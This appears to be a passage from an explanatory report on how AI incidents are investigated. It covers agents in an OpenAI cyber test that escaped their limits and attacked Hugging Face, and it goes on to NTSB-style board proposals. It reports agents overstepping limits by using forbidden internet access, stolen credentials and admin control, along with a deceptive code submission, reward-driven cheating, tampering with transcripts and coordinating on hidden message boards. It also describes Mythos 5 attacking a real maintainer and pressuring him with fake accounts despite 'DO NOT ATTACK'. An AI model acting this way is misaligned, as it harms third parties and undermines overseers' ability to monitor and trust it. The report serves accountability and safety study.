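The three investigators could not read all the material in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. They delegated most of the reading to other AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked what they could by hand but expected other errors to remain.

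The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Wijk and colleagues found no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model might have reduced this risk but would not have made the analysis reliable.

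At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, also contained outputs that the agents had deliberately altered. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, and they saw no sign of the intermediate steps they would have expected before successful large-scale tampering. But they could not rule out such tampering, because it might have left no trace in the transcripts.

OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts it gave the investigators. Both could be true if the monitors use a different record, but neither report establishes whether they do. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

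The Rogers Commission also had to allow for unreliable evidence, including witnesses with reputations to protect and a tracking system that wrongly listed the O-ring problem as closed. But it could check that evidence against launch film, telemetry and wreckage, which none of the witnesses had produced. An agent's transcript is both the instrument record and the testimony of the party under investigation, so records stored where the agents cannot reach them are especially valuable.

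### What OpenAI reported about itself

OpenAI's report covers the months before the attack and the company's response, which the outsiders could not examine. It describes several missed warnings. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. They shut the service down and replaced it, and the cyber tests resumed on July 7.

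According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the importance of the agents' communications at the time. When Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, after another internal alert.

This looks like what Vaughan called structural secrecy, because people in one part of the company had information that those in charge did not recognize as significant. But OpenAI's report does not identify the people who let the June run continue or give their reasons. The Rogers Commission questioned Mulloy and Reinartz in public about a similar decision. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response and said it was still reviewing its processes separately.

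OpenAI could also search its training records for the origins of the behavior. It reviewed millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. This supports the view that impossible assignments pushed agents toward cheating.

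The report is less convincing on remedies. OpenAI wrote that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI expanded that system after the incident, so detecting the same behavior in hindsight is weak evidence that the system would detect different behavior.

Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI's report also quoted very little of what the agents wrote to one another. Wijk and colleagues published many of the agents' messages, so even with redactions, the outside report disclosed more of them than OpenAI's did.

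### What a full investigation would need

METR had already described what it considers a proper investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. These would establish what the agents did, how training and working conditions produced the behavior, and whether the company's planned fixes would address the causes. The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this standard:

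| What METR asks for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to 13 |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | None |
| For deeper investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |
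| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

The lack of training data matters most for finding the cause. Transcripts can show that an agent decided to cheat, and its reasoning may suggest why, but they cannot show whether earlier cheating was rewarded in training. The public has only OpenAI's account of that. The Decoder reported that METR also saw a use for narrower investigations that establish basic facts quickly, which better describes the work at OpenAI.

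A later agreement gives some support to METR's claim about precedent. Anthropic, another AI developer, has engaged METR to investigate incidents in which a configuration error let its Claude models reach the open internet during tests. The agreement runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. It covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. These terms address several of the complaints about the OpenAI investigation, but Anthropic agreed to them voluntarily.

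### Replaying an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident that July. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on July 28, during a routine cyber test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The model had described its targets as simulated characters in the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

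*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., UK AISI, October 2026) examined whether that mistaken belief explained the attack. The researchers took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and added information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue from the edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they gave it the same information and asked whether an attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

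With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section stating "DO NOT ATTACK," it still attacked in three of 25 runs. A lack of information therefore cannot fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggested that the model was reasoning toward whatever conclusion let it finish the task, though they cautioned that their evidence about the cause was only indirect.

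The Rogers Commission could test small copies of the joint at different temperatures, but it could not rerun the night of January 27. It therefore could not check whether Lucas and the launch director would have objected to the launch, as they later claimed, if the engineers' warning had reached them. UK AISI, by contrast, could compare Mythos 5's statements about an attack with its actions, and the two often conflicted.

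Replay also has a weakness, because a model may realize that the situation is artificial. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results for this reason. In a wider set of 100 invented scenarios, Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. In the same scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models were also more likely to suspect that their behavior was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much the models had improved. The result for Mythos 5 is more reliable, since it raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs.

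UK AISI was also investigating an incident in its own test. Anthropic did a separate analysis, and AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for an independent review.

An investigator can replay an incident only if the model still exists and its owner grants access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model responsible for most of it and closed the model even to its own researchers. This was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented Wijk and colleagues from running a similar experiment on that model. OpenAI has kept the model in restricted storage, so a later investigation could still run one if OpenAI allowed it.

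## Proposals for a permanent AI investigation board and the objections to them

Wijk and colleagues could examine only what OpenAI agreed to show them. A permanent board with its own staff and legal powers could demand the evidence. The usual model is the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

### How the NTSB works

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 and separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticize the department's agencies. One of those agencies, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), writes and enforces aviation rules, while the NTSB does neither. The president appoints the NTSB's five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party.

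NTSB investigators can enter an accident site, take wreckage away for testing, copy company records and subpoena witnesses. The NTSB cannot employ a specialist in every aircraft, so it invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to join the investigation as "parties." The parties supply engineers, who work in groups led by NTSB staff. They may not send lawyers or insurers, or release information without permission. They can propose findings but have no part in the board's analysis or its vote on the cause. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to one investigation because the company had published information about the crash.

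The board publishes its evidence and a finding of probable cause. Federal law bars anyone from using the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, although courts can still admit the investigators' factual reports. The rule is meant to keep the search for a cause separate from disputes over who should pay damages.

The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. The FAA must respond to them within 90 days, but it may refuse to follow them. In September 2026 the NTSB rated 11 of 33 FAA responses unacceptable. The NTSB can also lobby Congress. According to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026), the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, told senators that the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport would not have happened if a safety bill then on hold in the House had been law.

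### Two weaker arrangements

When a commercial rocket fails without killing or seriously injuring anyone, the FAA usually lets the launch company lead its own investigation. The FAA approves the company's plan and observes the work, and the final report needs its approval. It can also delay the next launch, which gives it leverage that the outsiders at OpenAI did not have. But the company still gathers the evidence and writes the analysis.

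A SpaceX rocket carrying NASA cargo broke apart in June 2015, and the company's investigators, nearly all of them SpaceX employees, concluded that a strut had snapped well below its rated load. NASA did its own review and blamed SpaceX's design, because the company had used an industrial-grade part in a critical place without screening it properly. OpenAI and its outside investigators disagreed in much the same way about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In both cases, there was a second opinion only because someone outside the company happened to have access.

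The Cyber Safety Review Board came closer to the NTSB on paper. President Joe Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order called for review boards modeled on the NTSB, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*, although Representative Jim Langevin questioned whether the model would work. The resulting board was part of the Department of Homeland Security, had part-time members from government and industry, and lacked subpoena power. Even so, in 2024 it published a report that called a Chinese theft of email from Microsoft's customers preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

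In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed hacking group. Four Democratic senators later asked the homeland security secretary to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. The board was established under an executive order, so the administration could end it without asking Congress. Its Microsoft report suggests that a board can do useful work without subpoenas if the company cooperates. The way it ended is a stronger reason to establish an AI board by statute than to give one any particular power.

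### What the law required after the Hugging Face attack

A board can investigate only the incidents it learns about. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI concluded that OpenAI "arguably" did not have to report the attack under the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

All three states define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically, in four categories. Three of these require actual harm. The fourth has several conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

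- the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- it does so outside a test designed to bring out that behavior;
- the episode demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues reported in August that the agents had done so, which makes the deception condition easier to meet. The catastrophic risk condition remains hard to meet because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. The episode supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, that the duty to report depends on facts that usually emerge only after somebody has reported and investigated the incident. Even a mandatory report would have needed little more than a date and a short summary.

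California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. OpenAI did notify the European Union, whose AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But as GovAI points out, the EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons with the rest of the industry.

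A federal reporting bill summarized by Capitol Releases would avoid some of these problems. Developers of designated models would have seven days to report dangerous activity, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours.

### The proposals of 2026

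The idea is older than these incidents. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman was calling for a National Algorithms Safety Board by 2017. Three proposals from September 2026 are more specific. Arnold and Llerena argued for a federal body in a Guardian article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length. GovAI's brief focuses on reporting rules but also recommends mandatory independent investigations. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

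| Proposal | What would start an investigation | Powers | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal body, quoted by Common Dreams | Clear triggers, with the inquiry confined to the incident | Compel documents and testimony, examine the systems, bring in outside experts | A federal agency with priority over other investigations |
| GovAI | Sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including in training, testing and internal use | Rules on what data developers must keep, and follow-up on promised fixes | Investigators independent of the developer |
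| Markey's bill, described by Johnson | Agent-led hacks affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure, near misses, and weaknesses in the AI supply chain | Subpoena witnesses, with engineers and forensic experts on staff | Five Senate-confirmed members, at most three from one party |

Markey's trigger does not clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face is not a federal system, and it would be hard to classify as critical infrastructure. The attack was also not a near miss, which the bill describes as a hack "narrowly averted," because the agents got in. The board might still investigate it under its supply-chain mandate, since many developers use models and data that Hugging Face hosts. GovAI's trigger would cover the attack more directly, and would also cover a test in which agents escaped but harmed nobody.

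In November, amid a series of technology outages, a bipartisan bill proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers also proposed safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents. Support from both parties gives the idea a better chance than Markey's bill had alone. But if a small staff has to investigate ordinary cyber failures as well as AI incidents, it could have little time to work out why a model acted as it did, which is the question that most needs an AI specialist.

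### The case from Challenger

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are exposed to the same kind of drift that Vaughan described at NASA. It compares Challenger with the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and identifies four mechanisms in these cases: pressure to produce, false assurance from earlier success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

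The Boeing case involved self-certification, which Challenger did not. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers who objected. Barkett and colleagues see the same self-certification in AI, where companies write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. They argue that more internal rules would not help much, because people can follow every rule and still drift into unsafe practices. They want outside evaluators who do not depend on developers for money or access, and they recommend the NTSB as an example.

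Barkett and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their comparison. They chose their three cases for the quality of the records, and all three ended in disaster, so the cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to an accident. Safety researchers have resigned from AI companies, and the companies have revised their safety policies, but both facts are as consistent with learning as with normalization. For future work, they propose testing whether policy changes follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitive events, which would suggest drift. They also acknowledge that engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas the warning signs in AI are often unclear, and that AI companies know more about these dangers than NASA did.

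The paper gives a good reason to investigate early, though it does not establish that AI companies are drifting toward disaster. The shuttle's history supports early investigation more strongly than the paper does. By the end of January 1985, three of the four coldest launches before the Challenger accident had taken place, and all three had damaged field joints. An outside board that investigated near misses could have asked about temperature a year before the accident that killed seven people, rather than after it, as the Rogers Commission did.

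### Secrets, expertise and candor

Reagan could tell NASA to hand over documents and lend its staff, but no president can simply tell OpenAI to do so, and AI companies treat their models and training methods as trade secrets. The NTSB already investigates accidents involving private companies with trade secrets, such as Boeing. The law governing the NTSB restricts disclosure of those secrets, with an exception for public safety, and Arnold and Llerena want similar protection for AI developers. Under such a law, the board would decide what to leave out of its report, whereas OpenAI made that decision in the Hugging Face investigation. Some secrecy would still be justified, since a full account of a hack can help other hackers.

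A harder problem is that most of the expertise is inside the companies. Barkett and colleagues argue that the knowledge needed to evaluate frontier models comes from building them, so every year of progress widens the gap between developers and outsiders. The NTSB's party system partly addresses this. The NTSB has also investigated AI before, after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Using data from Uber, the board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and that its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It also criticized the company's safety culture.

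That system recorded its classifications in a form investigators could follow. Why a large model produced a given output is harder to determine, and agents may alter their own transcripts. A board would need its own computing power and staff who could use it, or it would be as outnumbered as the Rogers Commission was.

Lawsuits and prosecutions could also make people less candid, because an engineer who expects a prosecutor to read the interview will be guarded. Arnold and Llerena noted in the Guardian that Hugging Face went to law enforcement and that several attorneys general have taken an interest. Markey's board would not assign legal fault, and GovAI suggests pilot schemes to protect companies that report early. Barkett and colleagues point to aviation's anonymous, no-fault reporting system. Mandatory reporting would also help because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, companies that disclose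 voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

None of these measures would protect employees from retaliation by their own employer. After Allan McDonald testified to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol demoted him and reversed the demotion only under pressure from Congress. A board that relied on company engineers would need rules against retaliation as much as subpoena power.

### Causes in training, and the pace of change

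Air accident investigators can often examine the broken part, whereas the cause of an AI agent's behavior may lie in rewards spread over millions of training runs. This makes AI incidents harder to investigate, but the Rogers Commission's approach still applies, because it also looked beyond the failed joint to the years of decisions behind it. A training history is similar evidence, but a subpoena can't recover it once it has been deleted. That is why GovAI wants rules on which data developers must keep. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would also require companies to preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

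Proving the cause would be harder. An investigator might have to retrain a model without the suspect data to see whether the behavior disappeared, which could be very expensive for a large model. Replaying the incident is cheaper, but it tests the finished model and not its training. An AI board might therefore have to publish more tentative findings of cause than the NTSB usually does.

Critics can fairly object that the NTSB's current process is too slow for AI, since its full reports commonly take a year or more and a developer may have replaced the model by then. But the board sometimes makes urgent recommendations before its full report. In March 2025, less than two months after the collision near Reagan National, it recommended closing a helicopter route when planes were using certain runways, and the government acted at once. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar sequence for AI reports,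 with a simple notice first and the details after the company has dealt with the emergency. Organizational faults also tend to outlast models. OpenAI's staff missed several warnings before the attack, and replacing the model would not by itself help them recognize the next warning sooner.

### Who would act on the findings

The NTSB cannot ground an aircraft, but the FAA can, as it did with the 737 MAX in March 2019. An AI board would have no equivalent regulator to send its recommendations to. The Kill Switch Act would partly fill this gap. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Giving that power to a department rather than the investigators seems right, because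 a company will be less open with people who can shut down its product.

Most incidents will not justify a shutdown, though, and for those, GovAI's proposal to make developers plan their fixes and then check that they carried them out may matter more. The FAA's 11 unacceptable responses show that a board's recommendations can fail at this stage even when a regulator has to respond to them.

At a House hearing on December 2, 2026, members of a cybersecurity subcommittee indicated that existing legislation might be enough, White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Republicans complained the government was not enforcing the laws it had, while Democrats wanted new safeguards. Better enforcement might deter carelessness, but a prosecutor has to prove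 an offense and has no duty to tell other developers what went wrong. Arnold and Llerena argued in the Guardian that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to find out.

Political control is a more serious worry. The law allows a president to remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 Donald Trump nevertheless removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, without publicly citing any of those grounds. A fixed term protects a board member less than the law suggests, and an AI board might have to investigate companies that a president favors or depends on. An AI board created by statute would still be better protected than the Cyber Safety Review Board was, because a president could replace its members but would need Congress to abolish it. A legal duty to publish the evidence by a set date would also make it harder for new members to suppress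 an investigation.

### An accident too large to learn from

Barkett and colleagues point out that a large enough AI failure might do irreparable damage or leave evidence that nobody could interpret, and no board design can remove this difficulty. After Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, investigators could work out what had happened, and there were still institutions to reform.

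A board would be useless after such an event, so its value would depend on investigating smaller failures beforehand. Those investigations would help only if the smaller failures shared causes with the large one, which is uncertain. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left tens of thousands of readable messages, but a more capable system might leave far fewer. An outside board would be less likely than NASA's managers were to take a near miss as reassurance, but most of these proposals would not give it the power to stop the next test.
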